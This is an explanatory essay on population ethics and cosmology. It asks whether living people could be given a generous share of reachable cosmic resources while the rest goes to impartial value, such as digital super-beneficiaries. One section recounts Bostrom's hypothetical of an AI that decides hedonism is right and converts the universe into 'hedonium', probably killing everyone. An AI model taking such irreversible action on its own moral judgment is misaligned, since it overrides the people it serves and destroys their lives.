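# Satiable preferences and a generous share of cosmic resources for everyone alive

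## The proposed compromise and the ideas it rests on

Advanced artificial intelligence may make it possible to settle and use a very large part of the universe, first the solar system and then other stars and galaxies. A small literature in moral philosophy and AI policy deals with how to divide those resources between the people alive when this happens and the far larger number of beings who could come into existence later. A recurring proposal is to give everyone now alive a life of great abundance, which would take only a minute fraction of the resources, and use the rest for whatever is best from an impartial point of view. This is a compromise between two families of moral views, each of which can seem to leave nothing for the other.

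### Two moral views in conflict

On the impartial total view, the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, whoever has it and whenever they live. *Population Ethics*, part of an online introduction to utilitarianism, applies this to having a child. If the child will be happy, the birth makes the world better in itself, apart from what the child does for anyone else. By the same reasoning, a star that shines on empty rock is wasted, because its energy could support happy beings. Using a star to keep a handful of humans in luxury is nearly as wasteful if the same energy could support billions.

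Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion existing people, each with a welfare of 1. A planner can leave things alone, raise everyone's welfare from 1 to 2, or create some number of new people with a welfare of 1.5. Improving the existing lives adds ten billion units of welfare. Each new person adds 1.5 units, so on the total view, creating new people is better if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. Whole galaxies could hold far more people than that.

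The sums become even more lopsided if the new beings are digital. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. (Robert Nozick's older term is "utility monster".) For example, if the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life if it went to the digital minds. They describe nine routes to super-beneficiaries, including cheap copying, pleasure that does not fade with boredom, and thinking so fast that one calendar year contains thousands of years of experience. Once such beings exist, they write, a simple utilitarian would have to give them all resources and let humanity perish if it was of no further use. Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend this, but the reasoning also appears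 elsewhere. *The astronomical sacrifice dilemma* includes an estimate that delaying space settlement by a tenth of an attosecond, less time than light needs to cross a hydrogen atom, loses about as much potential value as the deaths of all 7.9 billion people then alive.

Person-affecting views pull the other way. They give sole or special weight to effects on people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose. Shulman and Bostrom quote a slogan from the philosopher Jan Narveson, that morality "is about making people happy, not making happy people". They go on to discuss several versions, which Tarsney and Thomas's ten billion people can help to tell apart:

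- On a strict view, possible people give the planner no reason to create them. The planner should improve the ten billion existing lives, however many happy people the alternative would create.
- On an extra-weight view, existing people count for more, but not infinitely more. If a benefit to one of them counts ten times over, creating new people is the better choice only when there are more than about 67 billion of them.
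- On an asymmetric view, there is no duty to create happy lives but there is a strong reason not to create miserable ones. The planner should turn down even a large gain for the ten billion if the price is a great many new lives not worth living.

Few people accept the strict view, since it would also leave no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, but it marks the opposite extreme. If possible people count for nothing, the living may divide every galaxy among themselves, and the slightest pleasure one of them takes in owning another galaxy outweighs all the lives that galaxy could have supported. People can reach much the same position out of self-interest. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* compares such people to NIMBYs ("not in my back yard"), residents who oppose new housing because they expect it to spoil their neighbourhood. Existing people might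 likewise keep the future population small because they expect to do better in a less crowded universe.

### The compromise and its four premises

The compromise relies on the two sides wanting very different amounts. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, supposes that most people have common-sense ideas of a good future while a smaller group holds the total view. The majority could turn the Milky Way into the utopia they want, the minority could have all the other galaxies within reach, and both would get a future close to the best they could imagine. Shulman and Bostrom apply the same idea with a different split, giving 0.01 per cent of resources to humans and 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries. *Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay, divides space into shells around the Earth, with the nearest for everyday human values and the outermost for values that scale without limit.

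Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) reach a similar position from a policy perspective in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They argue that a sufficiently rich world should satisfy a wide range of "resource-satiable" values whenever a minute fraction of its resources would be enough. They call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. They also argue that everybody alive at the transition to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) should get some of the benefit, because everybody will have borne some of the risk. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence.

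People could reach such a division by moral trade, an exchange in which parties with different values each get more of what they think good. Bob, who cares about littering, might start recycling if Annie, who cares about recycling, stops littering. How much the parties can gain depends on whether their values are resource-compatible, MacAskill's term for two views that can both be almost fully satisfied with the same resources. Someone who values bliss and someone who values wisdom could fill a galaxy with beings who are both blissful and wise. The same galaxy could not satisfy two believers who each want it used only to worship their own god. The compromise rests on the claim that the interests of living people and the aims of the total view are resource-compatible, which requires four premises.

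1. Resources are vast. The reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that spacecraft sent from Earth could still reach despite cosmic expansion, contains so much (20 billion galaxies, on MacAskill's figure) that a tiny fraction of it would make every living person immensely rich.
2. Living people's wants are satiable. A limited amount of resources satisfies them fully or almost fully, so that people lose little by giving up the rest.
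3. Impartial value grows roughly in line with resources. Twice as many galaxies can hold about twice as much of what matters, and a small loss of resources is therefore a small loss of value.
4. The division can last. Neither side later seizes what the other has, even if one of them becomes far more numerous or powerful.

The premise about impartial value has two consequences. First, because more galaxies always mean more value, someone who holds the total view never has enough and would take everything if given the choice, which creates the conflict. Second, giving up one part in ten thousand of the galaxies would lose that person only about one part in ten thousand of the value at stake, so a deal requires only a small sacrifice. The premise would fail if the last few galaxies mattered much more than the first, for example because some great good required all of them at once.

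Some people with impartial values think that value has a ceiling. MacAskill points out that if the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations, then everything humanity could add is a tiny part of the total. Each extra galaxy would then add almost as much value as the one before, so someone with this view would treat the reachable galaxies much as a total utilitarian does. If the ceiling instead applies only to the difference that humanity makes, a modest number of galaxies might already come close to it.

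The premise that the division can last differs from the other three because it concerns institutions and power. Shulman and Bostrom think it is fairly easy to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do very well, but much harder to devise an arrangement that stops one party from trampling the other later. The four premises also don't imply that anyone will adopt the compromise. *Stratified Utopia* is sympathetic to the idea but puts the likelihood of something like it at about 5 per cent.

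### Bounded, logarithmic and linear utility

Whether a want is satiable depends on how utility grows with resources, where utility is a number for how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences. Suppose there are a million units of resources, each enough for one comfortable life today. The table gives one person's utility from different amounts, as a percentage of their utility from the whole million. The formulas are illustrative and chosen for easy arithmetic. For r units, they are r/(r + 1) for bounded utility, the base-10 logarithm of r for logarithmic utility, and r for linear utility.

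| Units received | Bounded | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 99% | 33% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 67% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Someone with bounded utility has satiable preferences and is nearly content with 100 units, one ten-thousandth of the total. With linear utility, twice the resources are always worth twice as much, so the same 100 units are worth one ten-thousandth as much as the whole. The person with bounded utility would keep the 100 units rather than take a gamble with a 98 per cent chance of everything and a 2 per cent chance of nothing. The person with linear utility would stake the 100 units on any chance of everything better than one in ten thousand.

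Logarithmic utility falls between the two. It has no ceiling, but each step up takes ten times as many resources as the one before. (The zero in the top row only reflects where the scale starts.) One ten-thousandth of a million units gives 33 per cent of the utility of the whole, whereas one ten-thousandth of 10²⁰ units would give 80 per cent, since the logarithms are 16 and 20. So in a large enough universe, a small share can provide most of the utility of the whole, even for someone whose wants never run out. The whole is still four steps better than a one ten-thousandth share, however large the universe is.

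The same person can have preferences of more than one shape. In *Stratified Utopia*, the writer wants to go to parties at the weekend and also to maximise total well-being, but says the part that likes parties would not care if the universe turned out to be ten times larger. Some selfish wants are unbounded, though, and some moral wants are not linear. MacAskill notes that a person could coherently prefer 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to own galaxies the way others collect stamps. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* similarly distinguishes luxuries from lifespan. Extra space in a mansion soon stops mattering much, but the number of years a person could live grows almost in proportion to the resources they control.

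### Positional, non-replicable and external preferences

A person's wants may also depend on what others have, on one particular object, or on what happens far outside that person's own share.

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on having more or better than others, as when someone wants more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. This weakens the premise that wants are satiable, because no amount can put both rivals ahead. A non-replicable good is a particular thing that nobody can make again, such as the Earth, an original painting or the city of Jerusalem. This weakens the premise that resources are vast, because another billion galaxies would not contain a second one. An external preference is a wish about what other people have or do, or about how resources outside one's own share are used. This also weakens the premise that wants are satiable, since enlarging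 a person's own share does not satisfy the wish, and the premise that the division can last, since it gives people a reason to interfere with the other side.

MacAskill's example of an external preference is the environmentalist view that most of the accessible cosmos should remain a nature preserve for ever. A commenter on *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* suggests that some people may find an untouched universe more beautiful than one packed with joyful beings. The compromise relies on such wishes being weak or rare. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* gives the usual argument for this, that people's non-moral preferences mostly concern their own lives and not how matter is distributed across the universe. If so, abundance lets people with different tastes live differently without interfering with each other.

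### Why advanced AI makes the question practical

Without advanced AI, nobody now alive could expect to own or use a share of another galaxy. Bostrom and colleagues describe how superintelligence could change this by taking over nearly all human labour, including research, which would bring technology close to its physical limits much sooner. Automated spacecraft could then settle distant stars, building copies of themselves from the materials they find. The same research could also stop biological ageing from limiting how long people live.

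Longer lives matter because distant resources take a very long time to reach. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the average remaining life expectancy of people today at about 40 years. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, the figure would be around 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007). He considers this conservative because it ignores more radical possibilities, such as running a copy of a person's mind on a computer. People alive today might therefore own part of the reachable universe as well as help decide what happens to it. Advanced AI would also make possible the digital super-beneficiaries who are the other party to the compromise.

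MacAskill mentions that solar systems may be easier to defend than to conquer, in which case the first wave of probes might permanently determine who controls almost everything. He expects much of the bargaining to happen before widespread settlement, over claims to places nobody has reached. Bargaining this early may make agreement easier. Bostrom and colleagues note that nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence or where, and that most people would rather have a secure modest fortune than a small chance of an enormous one, so most have reason to agree to share the gains while the outcome is still uncertain.

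In July 2026, readers were debating AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario, written as a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In its epilogue, people hold permanent, tradable property rights over cosmic resources, and some buy up other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects to this and proposes shares that their owners cannot sell. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about the governance of space so that civilisation does not commit itself to one course too soon.

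## Physical estimates of what a generous share would cost

The fraction of cosmic resources needed to satisfy everyone now alive depends on the total available, which cosmology can roughly estimate. Cosmology can also help estimate losses that a simple count of stars leaves out, such as those from starting late or losing the nearest matter.

### How much is within reach

The expansion of space is accelerating, so light sent from Earth today would never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years. Astronomers can observe regions that are now up to 46.4 billion light years away, because those regions were much closer when their light set out. Fewer than 5 per cent of observable galaxies are still within reach.

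Ord estimates the number of reachable galaxies by multiplying the volume inside the limit by an estimated density of 0.0009 galaxies per cube a million light years across. This gives about 17.5 billion, which he rounds to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. He estimates that they contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. The common rule of thumb of 100 billion stars per galaxy gives 2 × 10²¹, near the bottom of his range.

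Arbital, an online reference work, gives an older figure of about 4 × 10²⁰ stars in its entry *Cosmic endowment*. This matches a calculation in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which found that probes launched at 99 per cent of light speed could reach 4.13 billion galaxies. Most of the fivefold gap with Ord's estimate comes from the density of galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies, so they had fewer than half as many per unit volume as Ord. Their probes also coast after a single launch and lose speed as space expands, whereas Ord's limit is for light. The two calculations also use different measurements of the expansion. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, gives a limit for light of about 15.4 billion light years, and Ord's longer radius adds nearly a quarter to the volume.

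A galaxy is a poor unit for dividing resources because the number of galaxies depends heavily on how faint an object can be and still count as one. Ord points out that if astronomers found many more small galaxies, the total would rise but the average galaxy would be less impressive. Stars would be a fairer unit, and mass would be better still.

### Shares for 8.2 billion people

The table shows four possible shares for everyone now alive, assuming 100 billion stars per galaxy. The last column converts each share into an equivalent delay, using Ord's estimate that about three galaxies become unreachable every year.

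| Each person gets | Total set aside | Fraction of 2 × 10²¹ stars | Fraction of 4 × 10²⁰ stars | Delay that loses as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 8.2 billion stars | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10 days |
| 12 stars | The Milky Way | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 months |
| 24 million stars | 2 million galaxies | 0.01% | 0.05% | Over 500,000 years |
| 1 galaxy | 8.2 billion galaxies | 41% | More than there are | About 3 billion years |

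Even the smallest of these shares is enormous by present standards. The Sun gives out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Ord puts humanity's power use at about 12 trillion watts. Someone who owned one star like the Sun would have more than 30 trillion times as much power as humanity uses now. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, but even one with a thousandth of its output would supply 30 billion times what humanity uses.

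Arbital estimates, on admittedly very rough assumptions, that a star surrounded by solar panels could power computers running at least 10²⁵ minds of human complexity. Giving one star to each living person would then use up room for about 8 × 10³⁴ such minds at a time. That is a very large number of lives, but only four parts in a trillion of those the reachable universe could support. Under the compromise, people with impartial values would judge the loss by that fraction rather than by the number of lives.

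A commenter on *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion* argues for stopping at the Milky Way, which has enough stars to give everyone alive a whole solar system. The commenter guesses that the galaxy holds less than a billionth of all reachable stars, and Ord's count puts the fraction at about one in 20 billion. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the Milky Way has 250 billion stars, which would raise each person's share from 12 stars to about 30.

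This assumes an equal division. *If the stars were given out today*, an online essay, instead divides the stars in proportion to present wealth. The 40 per cent of people with less than $10,000 would then get an average of 0.16 stars each from the Milky Way, compared with 400 for each millionaire. If the whole reachable universe were divided this way, the same group would average about 3 billion stars each. A small reserve can therefore be generous to everyone only if it is divided fairly evenly, while a very large one could be divided unequally and still leave the poorest with billions of stars.

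Giving everyone a galaxy is a different kind of proposal from giving them a smaller share, although people often mention it as if it differed only in size. *On owning galaxies* mocks the view, which it attributes to several well-known commentators, that shares in AI companies will soon buy whole galaxies and leave an underclass with "mere continents or major planets". In *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, the poor person owns a single galaxy. But one galaxy for everyone alive would take 41 per cent of what Ord thinks is reachable, which anyone with linear preferences would consider a large concession, and by Armstrong and Sandberg's count, there are only enough galaxies for half the population.

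Most owners would also get little from their galaxies. Only about 2 billion galaxies are close enough for a ship travelling at light speed to arrive and send a report back to Earth. At least three-quarters of the owners could never receive a report from their galaxies unless they left Earth for good. Most of the reachable universe is worth very little to anyone who stays near home, which is partly why the compromise looks attractive.

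### The cost of a delay

Ord's three galaxies a year amount to thousands of stars every second. As a proportion of what is reachable, the loss is about one part in 5 billion. It stays small for a very long time:

- A delay of a million years loses about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies.
- A hundred million years loses about 2 per cent.
- A billion years loses about 20 per cent.
- After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain within reach.

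The ten-year postponement of superintelligence in *AI 2040* would put about 30 galaxies out of reach if it also delayed settlement by ten years. Ord argues that a year's wait is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what people build in each galaxy, by even one part in 5 billion. The loss from delay is trivial compared with the rest of the reachable universe. The attosecond estimate in *The astronomical sacrifice dilemma* makes delay look unbearable because it compares the loss with the lives of people now alive. A century of negotiation over how to divide the cosmos would put about 300 galaxies out of reach, far fewer than the 2 million in a 0.01 per cent share.

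Waiting to launch can even make a ship arrive sooner. Suppose a ship could leave now at speed v₁, or after a delay d at a higher speed v₂. By Sandberg's condition, the later ship arrives first over a distance L if L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) is greater than d. Over a billion light years, at speeds near that of light, a speed increase of about one part in a billion makes up for a year's wait.

Stars also burn fuel while everyone waits, but Ord thinks this may not matter much. Less than 0.1 per cent of the mass of stars ever becomes starlight, whereas matter that spirals into a black hole releases 5.7 per cent of its mass as light. A civilisation that could capture that light would lose only a small part of its usable energy by starting late.

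### Why the nearest matter costs more than its mass suggests

A count of stars treats the Solar System like any other, even though every later settlement has to start from it. In Armstrong and Sandberg's account of how that might happen, machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They use the power to mine the planet, launch the material into orbit and turn it into more solar collectors, which beam back energy for more mining. Each batch of material takes five years to process, but because growth is exponential, the machines dismantle all of Mercury in 31 years.

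The collectors then power electromagnetic guns that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram self-copying machine and the fuel to slow down on arrival. In the design that uses the most energy, 15-tonne fusion probes leave at 80 per cent of light speed, two for every reachable galaxy. The launch takes about six hours of the Sun's output, assuming the collectors capture a third of it. Building the collectors takes less than 0.1 per cent of the planets' mass.

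Reserving the Solar System for living people would mean giving up almost nothing beyond the Sun if this launch were still allowed, but far more if it were ruled out. Suppose that only one probe may leave, and that all further expansion has to start from a star ten light years away. At a tenth of light speed, the probe would take 100 years to get there, and the machines might need another 40 to build a launch site. In those 140 years, about 420 galaxies, containing about 40 trillion stars, would become unreachable.

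A strict reserve of the whole Milky Way would cause a larger loss. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light years away, a journey of 5 million years at half the speed of light. If the main expansion had to wait for that journey, it would lose about 0.1 per cent of the reachable galaxies. That is still small, but it is ten times the 0.01 per cent share and about 20 million times the Milky Way's share of the reachable stars.

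Nearby matter also lets a group travel faster. Sandberg imagines two groups racing to a destination 200 light years away. The first has 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and travels directly at 83 per cent of light speed, arriving after 240 years. The second can reach only 55 per cent of light speed and would take 361 years. But if it first stops to collect resources from neighbouring stars, it can launch a much faster ship and arrive after as little as 214 years in total. It arrives before the first group if the stop lasts between about 7 and 40 years. A group that gave up the nearest stars could therefore lose a race for much more distant ones.

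Without a race, reaching other stars would take a modest amount of nearby matter. Sandberg calculates that if engineers could convert mass perfectly into energy, the mass of one solar system would be enough to send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to each of 10²² stars at 96 per cent of light speed. Larger self-copying machines would increase the conflict with people who wanted to use nearby resources to live on. If each machine weighed 500 tonnes, Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit, the fusion launch would take 11,400 years of sunlight that those people could otherwise use. Aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could cut the sunlight needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

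The terms of the deal therefore matter more than how many stars it includes. Living people could own the Solar System and the whole Milky Way if they granted early launch rights and a little building material. They may be reluctant to grant even this, since many will be attached to the Earth and nearby worlds.

### Usable energy, rival civilisations and speed

Nobody knows how much of the reachable matter a civilisation could use. Ord notes that 98 per cent of it is either dark matter, which physicists don't know how to handle, or very thin gas between the galaxies. Waiting might matter even more, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a civilisation that waited for the far future could do up to 10³⁰ times as much computing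 with the same energy. Ord treats this as an upper bound, because hardware may never work at such low temperatures. These uncertainties greatly affect how useful a star would be, but they have much less effect on the fraction that living people would take, since better technology makes everyone's stars more useful.

The size of the reachable universe depends on dark energy, which accelerates cosmic expansion. Ord assumes that the density of dark energy never changes, which fitted the measurements available in 2021 to within about 10 per cent. If the acceleration stopped, the number of reachable galaxies might be unlimited. If dark energy grew stronger, the expansion could tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and a long delay would be much more dangerous.

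Other civilisations could reach the galaxies first. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, models waves of self-copying machines that start at random and spread in every direction. If X is the average number of waves that would have reached a galaxy by now, the fraction of galaxies already filled is 1 − e⁻ˣ. X grows with the cube of a wave's speed because the wave sweeps out a volume. At a tenth of light speed, half of all galaxies would already be filled if about one in a million had started a wave, compared with one in a billion near light speed.

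The fact that the Earth has not been overrun suggests that such waves are rare, but less strongly than it seems to, because Kipping assumes that filled regions no longer produce observers, so any observer must live in an empty one. Even if only one galaxy in a billion produced a wave, there would be about 20 rivals among 20 billion galaxies. Rivals would reduce the total available and increase the losses from delay, because they could claim galaxies long before the expansion of space carried those galaxies away.

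The speed of the probes could change the total more than any of this. If they hold a constant speed, the number of galaxies they can reach is proportional to the cube of that speed, so travelling at half the speed of light gives an eighth of the galaxies reachable at light speed, and a tenth gives a thousandth. Probes that coast reach fewer, and Armstrong and Sandberg find that a single launch at half the speed of light reaches only 116 million galaxies. Sandberg adds that stopping every billion years to speed up again would extend the distance by 86 per cent, making the reachable volume more than six times as large.

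Dust limits how fast a probe can safely go. At 99 per cent of light speed, hitting a grain of about a billionth of a gram releases as much energy as a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40 probes for each galaxy so that one arrives. The number required rises exponentially with the amount of dust, and would approach 10¹⁵ if there were ten times as much. They regard the dust estimate as one of the weakest parts of their design.

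At a tenth of light speed, 20 million galaxies would still be within reach, and a 0.01 per cent share of them would give each living person about 24,000 stars. The hardest case is a top speed below about 0.2 per cent of light speed, which might be too slow to leave the Milky Way. Giving each person one star would then take 8 per cent of the stars within reach, which is no longer a minute fraction. With a 0.01 per cent share, about 820 people would have to share each star. If those stars were like the Sun, each person would still have about 40 billion times the power that all of humanity uses today.

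## The moral argument for a small reserved share

Even if a generous share for everyone alive would be a tiny part of what is within reach, whether anyone ought to set it aside is a separate question. Philosophers who discuss this question mostly argue from imagined choices in which someone decides the fate of the whole reachable universe at once.

### From astronomical waste to a reserved galaxy

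*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates what is at stake from an impartial moral perspective. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If computers powered by one star could carry out 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ of them, each star could support 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸. Delaying settlement by a century would therefore lose about 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ every second. With ten billion biological humans around each star instead, the loss would still be more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

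Bostrom, like Ord after him, concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason for haste. A utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years if it cut the risk of extinction or permanent collapse by one percentage point. Much of the case for a reserve rests on the same reasoning, that a small certain loss is worth accepting for a slightly better chance of getting everything else.

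Bostrom describes the reserve in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and Haggstrom quotes and criticises the passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). Bostrom imagines an AI instructed to do whatever is morally right. If it discovered that the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering, it might convert the reachable universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Everyone would probably die, because human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom suggests keeping the Milky Way for humans, animals and whatever they may become, which would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium.

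Bostrom says that he would be inclined to prefer the reserve, not that morality requires it. On the theory that the AI has discovered, the reserve is wrong because another available action would produce more pleasure. But he says someone can prefer it while still "placing great weight on morality". He also argues, more practically, that if the best proposal is so demanding that nobody will adopt it, promoting a nearly ideal one may do more good.

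Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, develop the idea at greater length. They imagine a genie that can do anything physics allows but cannot do its own moral reasoning, and ask what humans should wish for. They propose asking it to preserve the Earth and some region around it, and to make the rest of the cosmos as valuable as possible. The preserved region could be the Solar System or the whole Milky Way, with little loss to either goal.

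Baum and Owe also see the reserve as insurance. If the genie misunderstood the wish and filled the cosmos with something worthless, such as smiley faces, the Earth would still contain something of value, provided the mistake stopped at the boundary. They suggest that the reserve might even be the best outcome, if the Earth's living world has a value that replacing it would destroy. A mind that cared about that value would not regard the reserve as a concession. They find the overall case strong, but admit that they cannot definitively reject the argument for optimising the Earth as well.

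### Policies A, B and C

Shulman and Bostrom put numbers on the compromise by comparing three policies. The table adds rough entries for the outcomes that they leave unstated.

| Policy | Humans get | Super-beneficiaries get | Value on the total view | Value from an ordinary human perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Very little | 100% |
| B | 0% | 100% | 100% | Close to nothing |
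| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% | "90+%" |

They think it makes sense, before anyone knows the outcome, to make both A and B less likely in exchange for a better chance of C. This trade lets someone who is unsure which moral view is correct avoid a disaster under either one (there are formal methods for making such choices). It also lets a society whose members disagree give weight to both views. Even people who feel certain and don't care what the other side thinks may prefer a deal to a fight they could lose.

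We can check the last of these reasons with the figures in the table. Suppose that without a deal, one side wins everything and the other gets nothing. The human side should accept C unless its chance of winning is more than 90 per cent, and the impartial side should accept unless its chance is more than 99.99 per cent. If each has an even chance, the deal raises the human side from an expected 50 per cent to 90 per cent, and the impartial side from about 50 per cent to 99.99 per cent.

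The 90 per cent is the weaker of the two numbers. If policy C were worth only 40 per cent of policy A to living people, they would refuse it whenever they had an even chance of winning. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an online critique, points out that Shulman and Bostrom do not explain how they got the figure. Presumably they assume that more resources do little for people who are already extremely rich, but Bostrom questioned that assumption in 2003. He noted that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, but added that future technology might turn extra resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, whose value need not level off. Imagining the three policies cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what people would want with a kind of wealth that nobody has ever had. Different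 assumptions about how utility grows with wealth give very different figures.

Shulman and Bostrom think a consensus policy should also include safeguards against creating digital minds that suffer, even if the safeguards make humans somewhat worse off. Digital minds could be extremely efficient at suffering, and preventing this matters a great deal on the total view and on many other moral views. Humans can thrive without creating such minds.

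### The absolute size of the loss

Haggstrom objects that stating the reserved share as a fraction obscures the size of the sacrifice. He imagines Bostrom finishing the programming of a superintelligence and choosing between hedonium everywhere and hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way. The other galaxies are the same either way, so the choice affects only the Milky Way. Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Haggstrom asks how anyone who gives morality great weight could do that. Pointing to all the pleasure elsewhere seems to him like justifying a murder on the grounds that more than 7 billion other people are still alive.

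The reserve in policy C is much larger than the Milky Way. At 10²⁵ minds per star, 0.01 per cent of the reachable stars could support about 2 × 10⁴² minds at a time, or more than 10³² for every living person.

If value simply adds up across the universe, Haggstrom is right that the other galaxies are irrelevant to his choice. But he assumes that the outcome is certain and that no one is left who might resist it. Suppose instead that people who insist on policy B have a 50 per cent chance of getting it. They would do better to offer C if the offer raised their chance of success above 50.005 per cent. If the cosmos could hold more lives, the value of that small improvement and the value given up for the reserve would grow in the same proportion.

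This reply gives a strict maximiser a reason to bargain but not to be generous. Giving each person one star would take 24 million times fewer resources than policy C, and a maximiser would offer that, or less, if people would accept it. A maximiser who already had complete control would have no reason to offer anything.

Another problem with the comparison with murder is that everyone alive dies under the option Haggstrom thinks morality favours in his example, whereas the reserve only prevents new beings from coming into existence. Most people think killing is much worse than failing to create, though a strict maximiser would disagree. Haggstrom says he shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve and doubts only that it is consistent with giving morality great weight. His example is a good argument that nobody can both add up value across the universe and excuse a loss because it is a small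 fraction, but it does not settle which of those beliefs to give up.

There are reasons to doubt that value simply adds up across stars. Imagine a peaceful, rich and happy civilisation that never leaves the Solar System and dies out with the Sun in 5 billion years. If value is proportional to the number of stars in use, and 10²² stars are within reach, this civilisation achieves only about 10⁻²² of the possible value. It would then be better to gamble the civilisation on any chance greater than 1 in 10²² of filling every star, even if the gamble would almost certainly end in extinction. Many people find this absurd. But if they conclude that value levels off at about the size of one good solar system, the other galaxies hardly matter either, and the impartial side of the compromise has little reason to want them.

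### A theory that favours a human share

Group prioritarianism, a recent view in population ethics, supports a human share without treating it as a concession. Ordinary prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. This doesn't protect humanity from replacement, because ten very happy digital minds still add more value than the one human whose resources they use. Group prioritarians apply the idea to whole groups. They measure an outcome's value as g(H) + g(S), where H is the total well-being of humans, S is the total well-being of super-beneficiaries, and g is a function that rises more and more slowly. Once S is enormous, another digital mind adds very little, and keeping a human can add more. The best use of the Milky Way then depends partly on what happens in other galaxies, contrary to Haggstrom's assumption.

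Suppose that g is the square root and that super-beneficiaries get k times as much well-being as humans from the same resources. The best human share is then 1/(k + 1), which is about 0.1 per cent if k is 1,000 and about 0.01 per cent, the same share as in policy C, if k is 10,000. But if g is a logarithm, the best division is half each, whatever k is. The match with policy C therefore depends on choosing a function that nobody knows how to justify, and another reasonable choice would give humans 5,000 times as much.

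The theory's implications also depend on who belongs to which group. If humans and digital minds form a single group, the theory turns back into the total view. If each individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism. Even with sensible groups, it has strange consequences. For example, whether to give a chocolate bar to a modern Egyptian or to an equally happy foreigner could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

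The strong form of the theory also implies that adding a group makes a world neither better nor worse. It therefore gives no reason to create super-beneficiaries, but it implies that wiping out humanity once they exist would be wrong. The argument for the theory assumes that replacing humanity would be wrong, so the theory is not independent evidence for that claim. It does show that someone who cares only about well-being can consistently accept the claim.

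### Keeping the deal once super-beneficiaries exist

A deal that everyone would accept in advance may be wrong to enforce later. Before super-beneficiaries exist, a person-affecting view can give living humans priority over them, but once they exist, their interests count too. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of a basic income, which many people propose as a remedy for AI unemployment. If the government pays every mind equally and digital minds multiply quickly, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. If it instead spends the money where it does the most good, it may have to fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Digital minds could also outvote humans and change the rules.

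Protecting humans would therefore mean favouring them over minds with at least equal moral status, limiting how fast digital minds reproduce, or both. To test whether this would be fair, Shulman and Bostrom borrow two principles from earlier work by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Both concern beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience:

- Under substrate non-discrimination, such beings have the same moral status even if one runs on a computer and the other on a biological brain.
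- Under ontogeny non-discrimination, they have the same moral status even if they came into existence in different ways.

These principles rule out the simplest defence of a human reserve, which is that digital minds count for less because they are machines or because somebody built them. They still allow different treatment for minds that differ in relevant ways. But super-beneficiaries get more out of resources than humans do, and that difference seems to strengthen their claims.

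Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would accept the same rule for humans. Suppose people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would probably limit births, or require parents to set aside enough money to support their children. If people could copy themselves, governments would stop them from winning elections by making more copies, perhaps by having each person share one vote with their copies. Similar limits on digital minds would therefore not discriminate against them.

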